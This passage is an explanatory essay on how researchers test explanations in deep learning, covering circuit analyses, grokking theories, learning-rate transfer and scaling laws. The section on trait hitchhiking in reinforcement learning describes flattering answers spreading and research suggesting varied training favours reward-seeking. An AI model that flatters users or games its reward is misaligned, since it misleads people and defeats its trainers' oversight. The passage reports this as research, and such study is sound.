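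Suppose a neuron has to check whether two rearrangements, applied one after the other, move object 1 to place 5. The first moves object 1 to some middle place, and the second moves the object in some middle place to place 5. This works only if the two middle places are the same. The neuron receives a number from −4 to 4 for each of the two middle places, and these numbers add up to zero exactly when the places match. Enough neurons of this kind can identify any rearrangement.

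This account implies quite specific effects of tampering with the network. Stander and colleagues tried several changes on 128 trained networks:

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the weights that encode the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' numbers | 100% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

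The numbers still cancel if both signs are reversed, but not if only one is. The most interesting result is in the last row, where replacing the ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss, even though the networks had never trained with that function. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative sum, so a single neuron misses many mismatches, while the absolute value detects them all. The matrix algorithm gives no reason to expect this improvement.

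Stander and colleagues also explained why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. They proved that if a network counts the cosets shared by its answer and each candidate, its scores correlate with the sums in the matrix algorithm. The high share of explained variance would therefore be expected under either account.

### Testing an explanation with a proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices do appear in the weights, but each one only shuffles a small fixed set of vectors. For rearrangements of five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's input depends on where the matrix sends one particular vector, so the input can take only five values and is constant on cosets. In this respect, each team had described part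 of the same mechanism.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about accuracy. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and return an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong. Running the network on all 14,400 questions gives its exact accuracy without any understanding, but a good explanation should allow a shorter route:

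1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised version.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count a question as correct if that difference is too small to overturn the lead.

A vague or mistaken explanation gives an idealised network that differs a lot from the real one, so the guarantee is weak. Wu and colleagues used their own explanation to guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained on five objects, in a third of the time it took to check every question. They could not obtain a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

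This guarantee is better evidence than another correlation, because nobody can improve it by choosing a favourable measure. But it shows that the earlier accounts were incomplete rather than false, and other researchers might have derived better bounds from them. The new explanation also fell short of the 95 per cent guarantee for more than half of the networks, which may be because those networks work differently or just because the bounds were too loose.

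### How many explanations pass the tests?

The group dispute involved two explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for every explanation of a network's behavior in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

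They first listed every sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per sub-network, or roughly 45,500 in total.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looking for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the intermediate gates should. Both algorithms matched the same network perfectly, and the search found 159 ways to map them onto its neurons.

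Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

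The first search uses a weak test, since XOR has only four possible inputs and a sub-network may compute XOR in isolation but do little in the intact network. The second is more worrying because it uses interventions, which are supposed to rule out such cases.

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but one can check whether reasonable analysts would find the same one. Mahale (2026) did this in *Explanation Multiplicity* for GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 connections between components. The model's task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including the kind of ablation and the measure of success, and took every option from published software. Before running the main analysis, Mahale fixed a rule for converting each circuit into a short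 statement about its size and dominant layers.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections, and 73.2 per cent of pairs led to different statements. Early layers dominated in 48 per cent of cases and late layers in 44 per cent. Differences in circuit size accounted for much of the disagreement. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagreed, against 38.2 per cent for random circuits.

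But many of these circuits would not convince a careful researcher. A third of them had just ten connections, and average accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on circuit size, when guessing between the two names would give 50 per cent. The study covers one model and one task. It is best read as a warning against accepting whatever an automated search returns, and it doesn't show that thousands of well-tested circuits contradict one another.

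In a second experiment, Yavuz examined how many of the neurons in a single group are needed. The experiment started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, which gave a large language model a riddle about *The Lion King*. The model answered "Scar", but after Goodfire removed 18 neurons it answered "Simba", the main character.

Yavuz used three smaller models and up to 11 riddles per model, each of which required an intermediate answer. For example, one riddle asked who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each riddle, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate one. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the values of random neurons never did. Yavuz then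 tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. On the *Lion King* riddle, four, seven or eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

A simpler reading of this result than two rival circuits is that the neurons may all contribute to one mechanism. Yavuz found that the effects of single neurons roughly add up. Suppose that each of the twelve neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 4, any five neurons will change the answer, and twelve neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the margin is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. Consistent with this, Yavuz found that separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases in which the model was less confident, but in only 4 of 13 in which it was more confident, although Yavuz chose the dividing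 line after seeing some of the data. In cases where the neurons do share one mechanism, it is a mistake to treat a particular four of them as the circuit.

### When different descriptions agree

Having several explanations is a problem only if they conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: what a system computes and why, what algorithm and representations it uses, and how its physical parts carry this out. "It adds modulo 113" and "it rotates points around circles" are both true of Nanda and colleagues' network, at different levels. Two descriptions at the same level can also agree, as the trigonometric and matrix accounts of modular addition do.

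Some of the XOR readings may be compatible in a similar way. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. The neuron is an OR gate if "on" means activity above 0.5, and an AND gate if it means activity above 1.5. Both readings are accurate but crude descriptions of a neuron that counts its true inputs, and they conflict only if we insist that it must be one gate or the other.

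But differences of level can't account for every disagreement between explanations. Méloux and colleagues compared explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification, and found that they still conflicted. They suggest that one could settle for explanations that predict and control behaviour, even if several do so equally well, and point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to match the network's activity at every layer as well as its outputs, and they argue that the ideal explanation of this kind is unique.

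Mahale discusses a similar objection, based on a finding by Bayat Makou and colleagues that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation. If GPT-2's circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Mahale found that they agreed hardly more often than expected by chance, given how accurate each was. This counts against the circuits being interchangeable, but it doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, because two incomplete copies of one mechanism could fail on different sentences.

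I think the reply works when somebody can translate one description into the other, as Wu and colleagues partly did for the group networks, but not when the two descriptions imply different results for the same intervention. Swapping the ReLU for the absolute value was useful because the descriptions implied different results for it.

### Checks for a proposed mechanism

Researchers have no agreed procedure for judging these claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework. The cases above suggest four checks.

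Evidence for faithfulness should include interventions on the circuit and on everything outside it, with controls that resemble normal activity. A random set of neurons is not a sufficient control. When Yavuz patched the riddle neurons with values from an unrelated riddle, the margin fell roughly half as much as with the matching values, so part of the original effect came from disruption alone. It also helps to see the raw loss or accuracy alongside the percentage change.

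Completeness concerns what the explanation leaves out. In the modular addition network, 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Replacing their activity with the formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent, but the other 79 neurons were left unchanged. Completeness is harder to judge in language models, because they can have backup parts. Yavuz cites earlier work on GPT-2 small in which other attention heads took over when researchers disabled the main ones. An ablation can therefore make an important part look dispensable, and a circuit that omits the backups will wrongly predict what happens when the main heads are disabled.

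To test whether an explanation is unique, researchers can repeat the search with other defensible settings and report how often they reach the same conclusion. Mahale proposes a formal version in which the analyst lists the acceptable settings, fixes a rule for turning circuits into claims, and reports the share of settings that support the most common claim. For GPT-2 this share was 41 per cent, about half of Mahale's most lenient threshold of 80 per cent. If there are only two or three serious candidates, it is more useful to find an intervention for which they imply different results.

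Coverage is the range of networks and inputs for which the mechanism holds. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other numbers of layers and other prime moduli. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a very different network, which answers by generating an image. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm for all such networks, but it cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led to a qualitatively different mechanism.

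Chughtai and colleagues separate the claim that networks share a general principle from the claim that they learn the same details. All their networks seemed to follow the same principle, but the matrices they used and the order in which they learned them varied with the random seed. Even within one model, an explanation can cover only a narrow range of inputs. Yavuz's neuron groups had similar effects when the same riddle was reworded, but on other riddles they reduced the margin by only 9 to 18 per cent.

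## Judging predictions of new cases

Researchers can confirm a mechanism by intervention and still not know whether it holds outside the network they studied. To find out, someone has to use the mechanism to predict what will happen in a new case, then check the result. Without this test, it is easy to accept a worthless explanation.

### Why prime numbers fit the curves

In their parody, Jeffares and van der Schaar averaged counts of prime weights over ten seeds, and the counts tracked test performance in both double descent and grokking. They also offered a mock mechanism, in which number patterns hidden in the data push training towards prime weights.

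The count works because it follows the size of the weights. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a weight between −1.5 and 1.5 cannot round to a prime. In the grokking network, most weights start close to zero and grow only later in training, as test accuracy rises. In the double descent experiment, the number of weights also increases along the axis, so larger networks have more chances to contain a prime. Weight size is therefore a confounder, since it changes along with both the count and the test results.

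An intervention would expose the problem. In a ReLU network, multiplying everything that feeds into a hidden layer by ten and dividing the weights that lead out of it by ten leaves every output and the test error unchanged, but it changes the number of primes. A new case could also expose the problem. In the transformer that Varma and colleagues followed through training, the weights shrank as the network generalised, so a count that follows weight size should fall there while test performance improves.

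Jeffares and van der Schaar suspect that an explanation based on the confounder, weight size, rather than on primes would also offer little insight beyond these two experiments.

### Accommodation and the risk of overfitting

A researcher could count thousands of different things in a network and, with enough patience, will eventually find one that fits two known curves. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, in *Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), compare this kind of accommodation to fitting a curve through noisy data. A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points with different x-values, even if the points are pure noise, so the perfect fit is no evidence for the polynomial. But if a researcher fits a curve to seven of the points and it passes close to the other three, the curve probably reflects a real pattern.

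On this view, a successful prediction is valuable mainly as evidence that the theory does not overfit. If we already know that a researcher guarded against overfitting, for example by using a rule that penalises each extra coefficient, it makes no difference whether the theory came before or after the data. Someone who carefully fitted a curve to all ten points may even have the better curve, because it rests on more data. The order matters when we can't see how many alternatives a researcher tried and dropped, and readers of deep learning papers usually can't.

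John Maynard Keynes went further and thought it irrelevant whether a hypothesis came before or after the data, because how well data support a hypothesis depends on the content of both. For example, astronomers had known about the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein derived the right value from general relativity in 1915. The drift still counts as strong evidence for the theory, because the theory had no constant that Einstein could adjust to get the answer.

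So an old result can be a fair test, because its date matters less than whether anyone used it to choose or adjust the explanation. A new experiment can still be a poor test if it closely resembles the experiments that the explanation came from. Readers can rarely check whether a result influenced an explanation, so Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and method before running the experiment.

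### From circuit efficiency to a critical dataset size

The best-known predictions about grokking come from the theory of circuit efficiency, whose three ingredients were enough to produce grokking in a simulation. Varma and colleagues derived the predictions by asking what happens when the training set grows by one example. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer for the new example, but a memorising circuit usually has to store it, which takes larger weights. Memorising should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, while generalising should stay equally efficient.

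With very few examples, say fewer than five, memorising should be more efficient than generalising. At some larger number, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size, the two kinds of circuit should be equally efficient. The network should grok well above this size, where weight decay favours generalising circuits, but not well below it, where weight decay favours memorising circuits. Some tasks may not have enough possible examples to reach the critical size.

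They derived four predictions and tested them mainly on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113.

**Efficiency.** They trained networks on random labels to isolate memorising, since such labels leave nothing to generalise. They used large training sets to isolate generalising, and checked that the known trigonometric algorithm accounted for more than 95 per cent of the size of the network's scores. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to give equally confident answers, but the generalising networks did not. Results varied widely with the random seed, and the most efficient memorising networks could be more efficient than generalising ones.

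**Ungrokking.** If a network that has grokked continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising. The network should then lose its ability to generalise, although it already answers every remaining example correctly. This differs from the forgetting of old tasks that often occurs when networks train on new examples, because here the experimenter only removes examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the examples and then on subsets of various sizes. With small enough subsets, accuracy on the excluded examples fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, and the transition from high to low accuracy was sharp.

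**Independence from weight decay.** The theory compares two efficiencies, and neither depends on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. Stronger weight decay may make the network forget sooner, but it should not change how much the network forgets in the end. The curves for different strengths almost coincided. Ungrokking also appeared in many of nine further tasks, and in most of them the transition point did not depend on weight decay.

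In **semi-grokking**, test accuracy rises late but only part of the way. This might happen near the critical dataset size, if a network settles on a mixture of both circuits. Varma and colleagues note that the theory did not strictly imply semi-grokking, because under it a network could also settle entirely on one circuit. They trained networks with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, and at least six of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training.

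One run with 1,532 training examples shows why semi-grokking is hard to interpret. Its test accuracy rose to about 55 per cent after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100 per cent. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalised fully with more training. They suggest that a network may find a series of generalising circuits, each more efficient than the last but slower to learn. The idea is reasonable, but they added it after seeing the plateaus, and it departs from the simple picture of two competing circuits.

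### Is there a single critical size?

In an appendix, Varma and colleagues report that the balance a network reaches depends on whether it starts from random weights or from a solution that generalised. Networks trained from random weights reached about 70 per cent test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while ungrokking networks, which started from a solution that generalised, ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point should make no difference.

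They also found that networks that started with a generalising solution always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. Training from random weights had therefore missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

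This weakens the theory less than it might seem to, because ungrokking still occurs and weight decay still plays only a minor role. But the theory describes which solution is best, and these results show that gradient descent doesn't always reach it. The theory of neural collapse had the same gap.

The four predictions are also weaker evidence than four separate successes would be. The efficiency result tests the theory's premise, and the ungrokking threshold and its independence from weight decay both follow from that premise. Semi-grokking was only one of the outcomes the theory allowed. Ungrokking provides most of the support for the theory, because it was new and few people would have expected it.

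### When a rival theory makes no prediction

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether other theories of grokking could have made the same predictions. One of the researchers replied that if grokking is slow because good internal features are hard to learn, ungrokking should not happen, since the network has already learned those features. The researcher added that theories based on large initial weights or on spikes in the loss imply nothing about ungrokking.

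The theory that training wanders at random among solutions doesn't explain why removing data makes a network ungrok. If a network can wander away from a solution that generalises, it should eventually ungrok even on unchanged data. The team never saw this, though they often trained networks for much longer than the networks took to grok. If a network can't wander away, removing data shouldn't make it ungrok.

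The reader thought that a theory of grokking should lose credit if it makes no prediction about a closely related effect. The researcher replied that scientists have to work with partial hypotheses, which make predictions about only a few questions. Both are partly right, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose someone who has never heard of circuit efficiency gives ungrokking a 20 per cent chance, and circuit efficiency raises this to 90 per cent. A theory that implies nothing about ungrokking leaves the chance at 20 per cent. If ungrokking then occurs, the odds of circuit efficiency against that theory improve by a factor of 90/20, or 4.5.

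This calculation assumes the theories are competing to be the whole explanation, but they may be compatible. Large initial weights could slow the generalising circuit, which would supply the third ingredient of Varma and colleagues' theory in tasks where that ingredient is otherwise missing. A theory that makes no prediction about ungrokking can still be true as part of the explanation, but there is less reason to think it is the whole explanation.

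The same researcher said that the team's attempts at numerical predictions had mostly failed. They had expected the size of a circuit's weights and the confidence of its answers to be related by a power law, like the one built into their simulation, but nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict it. The mismatch may be partly a measurement problem, because networks trained on random labels may not memorise in the same way as networks that later grok. Anyone judging a theory by its predictions still needs to know which ones failed.

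### What makes a prediction impressive

A prediction is more impressive if it is surprising, if it is numerical, and if the new case is far from the original one. These qualities are separate. Ungrokking was surprising, but nobody calculated in advance how many examples it would take. A rough scale makes it easier to compare predictions:

| Quality | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
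| Surprise | Rivals imply the same result | Rivals imply nothing | A serious rival implies the opposite |
| Precision | Only a direction | A definite shape, threshold or lack of change | A number or formula |
| Distance | Same set-up with a changed setting | Different task or component | Much larger or very different system |

The number of points is a matter of judgement, and distance is the hardest part to judge. A change that looks small can make an explanation fail, while a model a thousand times larger may behave much like a small one.

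### Choosing a learning rate for a model nobody can afford to tune

Some predictions matter because the experiment is too expensive to repeat. The best learning rate for a network usually changes with its width, the number of units in each layer. A laboratory can try dozens of learning rates on a small model but may be able to train its largest model only once.

In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues predicted that the best learning rate would stay nearly the same across widths if one rescaled the initial weights and the step sizes in a particular way. Part of the reasoning is simple. A unit in a hidden layer adds up n weighted inputs. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. These changes tend to line up with the inputs, so the unit's total changes by an amount proportional to

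n × learning rate

If a network is 16 times as wide, the same learning rate changes each unit's total 16 times as much. Keeping the change the same requires dividing the learning rate for the hidden layers by 16, so a rate of 0.004 in the narrow network becomes 0.00025 in the wide one. The full method has different rules for the input and output layers.

Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7 per cent as much compute as the training run. The method therefore predicted numerical settings for a model almost 170 times larger. Settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, did not transfer reliably. The theory dealt only with changes in width, although in experiments the learning rate often transferred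 across other changes too.

But a successful forecast doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was right. Keeping the updates stable makes it plausible, but not certain, that the best learning rate will transfer. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci et al., 2024) found that under this scaling, sharpness is nearly the same at different widths for much of training. That would help explain the transfer, since sharpness limits how large the learning rate can be before training becomes unstable.

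In *Weight Decay May Matter More Than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice*, Kosson and colleagues (2025) dispute part of the original reasoning. In their experiments on language models, the weight changes lined up with the inputs as assumed only briefly, at the start of training. After that, weight decay kept the updates comparable across widths. The researchers could largely replace the special scaling with a different warm-up, the period when the learning rate gradually rises. If they are right, the method made correct predictions for large language models even though one of its main assumptions was false for most of training.

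### Accurate forecasts with a disputed cause

Scaling laws are another case where forecasting is separate from explaining. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the company forecast GPT-4's final loss on a set of computer code by fitting a power law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and it proved accurate. On the scale above, the forecast gets full marks for precision and distance, but it was not very surprising, because similar curves had already held over a wide range.

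Researchers still disagree about why the loss follows a power law. In a theory by Eric Michaud and colleagues, a network learns many separate skills, and larger networks learn more of them. If networks learn the most useful skills first and the usefulness of the rest falls as a power law, the loss also falls as a power law. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan instead treat learning as approximating a smooth function on data that vary in d independent ways. Their theory predicts that the loss falls with model size as a power law with an exponent of about 4/d.

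Both theories can fit almost any measured exponent. An exponent of 0.1 could mean that the usefulness of skills falls off at a certain rate, or that the data vary along about 40 dimensions. Either theory predicts the exponent only if someone measures that rate or the number of dimensions separately and calculates the exponent from it.

Not knowing why a scaling law holds can waste computing power. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used scaling laws to find that the best model size grew as the 0.73 power of computing power. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent close to 0.5. With 100 times as much computing power, the model should be about 29 times larger under the earlier rule, but 10 times larger and trained on much more data under the later one. DeepMind's Chinchilla, built by the later rule, beat a model four times its size that had used about the same computing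 power. Both teams had fitted smooth curves to real measurements, but the curves alone could not show which experimental choices, such as the learning rate schedule, affected the exponents.

### Calculating an exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) got further in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language*. For the case where the amount of training data limits the loss, they calculated the exponent from two properties of the text.

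The first property is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows. Suppose that it falls as distance^(−b). A connection measured from D tokens has random error of about 1/√D, so a model can detect it only up to the distance at which the two are equal:

distance^(−b) = D^(−1/2), so distance = D^(1/(2b))

More data therefore allow the model to use a longer stretch of context. The other property is how much longer context helps in principle. Suppose that the uncertainty about the next token, above its eventual floor, falls as distance^(−c). Substituting the usable distance gives a loss above the floor that falls as

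D^(−c/(2b))

For example, if b were 1 and c were 0.3, the exponent would be 0.15, and ten times as much data would cut the reducible part of the loss by about 29 per cent. The formula has no constants that can be adjusted to fit the loss curve.

Cagnetta and colleagues compared the formula with language models similar in design to GPT-2 and LLaMA, which they trained from scratch on two very different collections of text, TinyStories and WikiText. The predicted exponents matched the measured ones well. This is a much better test than fitting an exponent and naming a cause afterwards, because both of the formula's inputs describe the text.

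The result gives the exponent for data but not for model size or computing power, and the two collections are tiny by the standards of commercial training. It also assumes that the model can learn efficiently from all the connections detectable in the data. A design that learned more slowly could have a worse exponent on the same text. Long passages almost never repeat exactly, so researchers can't measure their predictability just by counting, and estimates of c depend partly on already having a good language model. A stronger test would be to calculate exponents for new languages, or for computer code, before anyone trains the models.

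### Predicting which traits reinforcement learning spreads

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, and it can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. In evolutionary biology, the Price equation describes a similar process. In a simplified form, it gives

change in a trait's average = step size × covariance of the trait with reward

The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to receive more reward than others. Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's answers are flattering, with an average reward of 0.7, and the rest average 0.5. The overall average is 0.54. With a step size of 1, each answer's probability is multiplied by 1 plus its reward minus the overall average. The total probability of flattering answers therefore grows by 16 per cent, from 20 to 23.2 per cent. This happens even if flattery itself adds no reward and only tends to appear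 in answers that are better for other reasons.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) first tests this idea on a simple policy that stores a separate probability for each action in a fixed list. Reward depended on an action's hidden quality, and the experimenters varied how a yes-or-no trait was related to that quality while keeping the reward function the same. Traits became more common when they went with reward and rarer when they went against it. The researchers then checked whether the equation could track traits in small language models.

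Tracking a change is easier than predicting it. The full Price equation is an accounting identity, so it always balances if one measures all its terms after the fact. It becomes a forecast only if someone measures the covariance early and uses it to predict how common the trait will be later. Such a forecast is risky for a language model because all its outputs depend on the same weights, so rewarding one answer changes the probability of others. The covariance also changes during training.

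Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it, so that people can measure claims they have mostly argued about in words. The team checked the decomposition in several kinds of reinforcement learning and on different models. The framework also implies that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking, where a model works out what will be rewarded and does that.

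*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a mathematical toy model. A habit that works in only one environment is reinforced only there, whereas reasoning about reward can be reinforced in every environment. In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so each tenfold fall in the initial probability of reward-seeking requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

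That line makes the toy model unusually easy to test. One could train language models with the same amount of compute on different numbers of environments, vary how often they reason about reward at the start, and see whether the boundary has the predicted shape. Checking that a decomposition adds up in existing training runs is a different, easier test. It would show that Apollo Research has measured the pressures correctly, but a prediction about the effects of more varied training could still be wrong.

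### Scoring two accounts of grokking

To compare rival explanations, one can follow five steps:

1. List the predictions of each explanation, including the failed ones, and note which results its authors used to build it.
2. Leave out any result that could not have gone against the explanation.
3. Work out what each rival implies about the remaining results.
4. Grade each success for surprise, precision and distance.
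5. Keep failures in a separate column, so that a few easy successes cannot cancel them out.

Circuit efficiency can be compared in this way with Tian's 2025 theory, which divides grokking in two-layer networks into three stages. First, the last layer fits the training data using nearly random features. Then the hidden units learn useful features independently. Finally, the units interact, so that those with similar features push each other apart. In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026), Xu tested parts of the theory on addition modulo 71, using 2,048 hidden units and training on 40 per cent of the possible questions.

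Xu first checked a theorem about the direction of the push between similar units. The predicted sign was right for 86.5 per cent of the 200 most similar pairs at epoch 50 and 98.5 per cent at epoch 300. When Xu replaced the network's squaring activation function with ReLU, agreement reached 100 per cent by epoch 500. This result fails the second step because the sign rule follows from the algebra of inverting a matrix and holds for any set of features, including random ones. Any disagreement must come from how the check was calculated, so the result can't count for or against the theory as an account of grokking.

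Xu also proposed a way to detect the push from the weight updates. With the squaring function, recent updates collapsed onto two main directions in all 15 runs that grokked and in none of the 15 runs without weight decay. With ReLU, the networks still grokked, but this signal appeared in none of 15 runs. Xu connects this to another of Tian's theorems, which distinguishes activation functions that concentrate features from those that spread them out. The connection is plausible, but it explains a failure of Xu's own signal after the fact, so it doesn't count as evidence for Tian's theory. The signal also couldn't give advance warning of grokking, since it typically appeared 35 epochs after test accuracy had reached 99 per cent.

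A better test concerns timing. Tian's theory implies that the time to grok is inversely proportional to the weight decay. If so, multiplying the two should always give the same number. Xu's measurements allow a check:

| Weight decay | Epoch of grokking | Weight decay × epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 102 | 0.051 |
| 0.0002 | 101 | 0.020 |
| 0.0001 | 174 | 0.017 |
| 0.00005 | 312 | 0.016 |
| 0.00001 | 1,527 | 0.015 |

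The rule works well when weight decay is weak. When weight decay is cut from 0.00005 to 0.00001, the rule predicts a fivefold delay, to epoch 1,560, and the network grokked at epoch 1,527. The rule fails when weight decay is strong, since raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 did not change when the network grokked. The first four rows are medians of five runs, but the last is a single run.

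With these results, the two accounts score as follows:

| Prediction | Surprise | Precision | Distance | Failures and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency: memorising gets costlier with more data, generalising does not | 1 | 1 | 0 | Expected power law not found |
| Circuit efficiency: ungrokking below a threshold | 2 | 1 | 1 | Threshold depends on the starting point |
| Circuit efficiency: final accuracy after ungrokking does not depend on weight decay | 1 | 1 | 1 | Holds for most tasks, not all |
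| Tian: time to grok is inversely proportional to weight decay | 0 | 2 | 0 | Fails at strong weight decay |

Semi-grokking is left out because the circuit efficiency theory allowed either outcome. Tian's rule for when grokking occurs gets no credit for surprise, since other accounts also imply that weaker weight decay delays grokking. It gets full credit for precision because only a specific theory predicts how much grokking is delayed.

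Circuit efficiency made more surprising and wider-ranging predictions, while Tian's theory has the better numerical result. The comparison is uneven because Varma and colleagues designed experiments to test their theory's boldest implications, whereas Xu tested only parts of Tian's. It also doesn't require choosing between the theories, since circuit efficiency concerns which solution a network ends up with and Tian's theory concerns how long the network takes to reach it.

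A single experiment could test both. Researchers could take two-layer networks that have grokked in Tian's set-up, reduce their training data, and continue training with several strengths of weight decay. Circuit efficiency implies that the networks should all reach about the same test accuracy. If Tian's timing rule also applies in reverse, halving a weak weight decay should double the time they take to reach it.

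## Which standard researchers use when they call a puzzle resolved

Researchers rarely score rival explanations like this before they call a puzzle resolved. The field has no agreed rule for when a phenomenon counts as explained, and there seems to be no systematic survey of how researchers use the term "explained".

Researchers' writing suggests a rough working standard. Theorists usually call a phenomenon explained once somebody has derived it under stated assumptions and the result agrees with experiments. They ask for more when several theories fit the same data. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks instead want a causal account of the particular network. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from a handful of documents and partly from individual word choices.

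### The evidence available

Jeffares and van der Schaar counted 389 papers at three large conferences in 2024 that mention double descent, grokking or lottery tickets. But a paper can mention one of these without claiming to explain it, and nobody appears to have sorted papers on these phenomena by what they claim.

The closest thing to a survey is *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which covers only interpretability research. It compares 186 claims with the methods behind them, ranking both on a ladder where the first rung is a correlation and the second is the effect of an intervention. A claim that ranks above its method is an overclaim. For example, researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to read some property from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but claiming that the network uses it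 would be an overclaim.

Language models did the rating. The share of overclaims was 34 per cent in DeepSeek-V3's ratings and just over 50 per cent in GPT-5.2's. Agreement between the raters was between 0.52 and 0.64, depending on the type of paper, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overclaiming therefore looks common, but the exact rate is uncertain. In a smaller audit, Diaz-Rodriguez examined whether ten interpretability papers disclose the assumptions that their causal claims depend on.

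Neither audit covers theory papers or shows what researchers would accept as a resolution. Documents that take stock of the field are more informative about this. Six from 2025 and 2026 are especially direct:

- two broad reviews, by Simon and colleagues and by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who wrote *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026)
- two position papers on deep learning's puzzles, by Jeffares and van der Schaar and by Andrew Gordon Wilson, who wrote *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*
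- two papers on explanation in interpretability, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi and in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025)

This sample is small and not random. People who write about standards probably care about them more than most, so everyday practice may be looser.

### How one review uses the word "explained"

The April 2026 review by Simon and 13 colleagues is the best test case because it covers many phenomena and describes some as better understood than others.

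| Phenomenon | What theorists have | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | A derivation of the best arrangement of features | Explained |
| Quantities that stay constant in training | A derivation from symmetries, which also covers other networks | Follow from the symmetries |
| Sharpness levelling off near 2/η | A theory whose predicted trajectories match experiments | "More is understood" |
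| The earlier rise in sharpness | A proof for deep linear networks | No quantitative explanation yet for realistic networks |
| Transfer of learning rates between widths | A theory of infinitely wide networks, and successful forecasts | Theory does not fully account for the success |
| A formula for the first layer's weights | Often strikingly accurate predictions | Only partial explanations |
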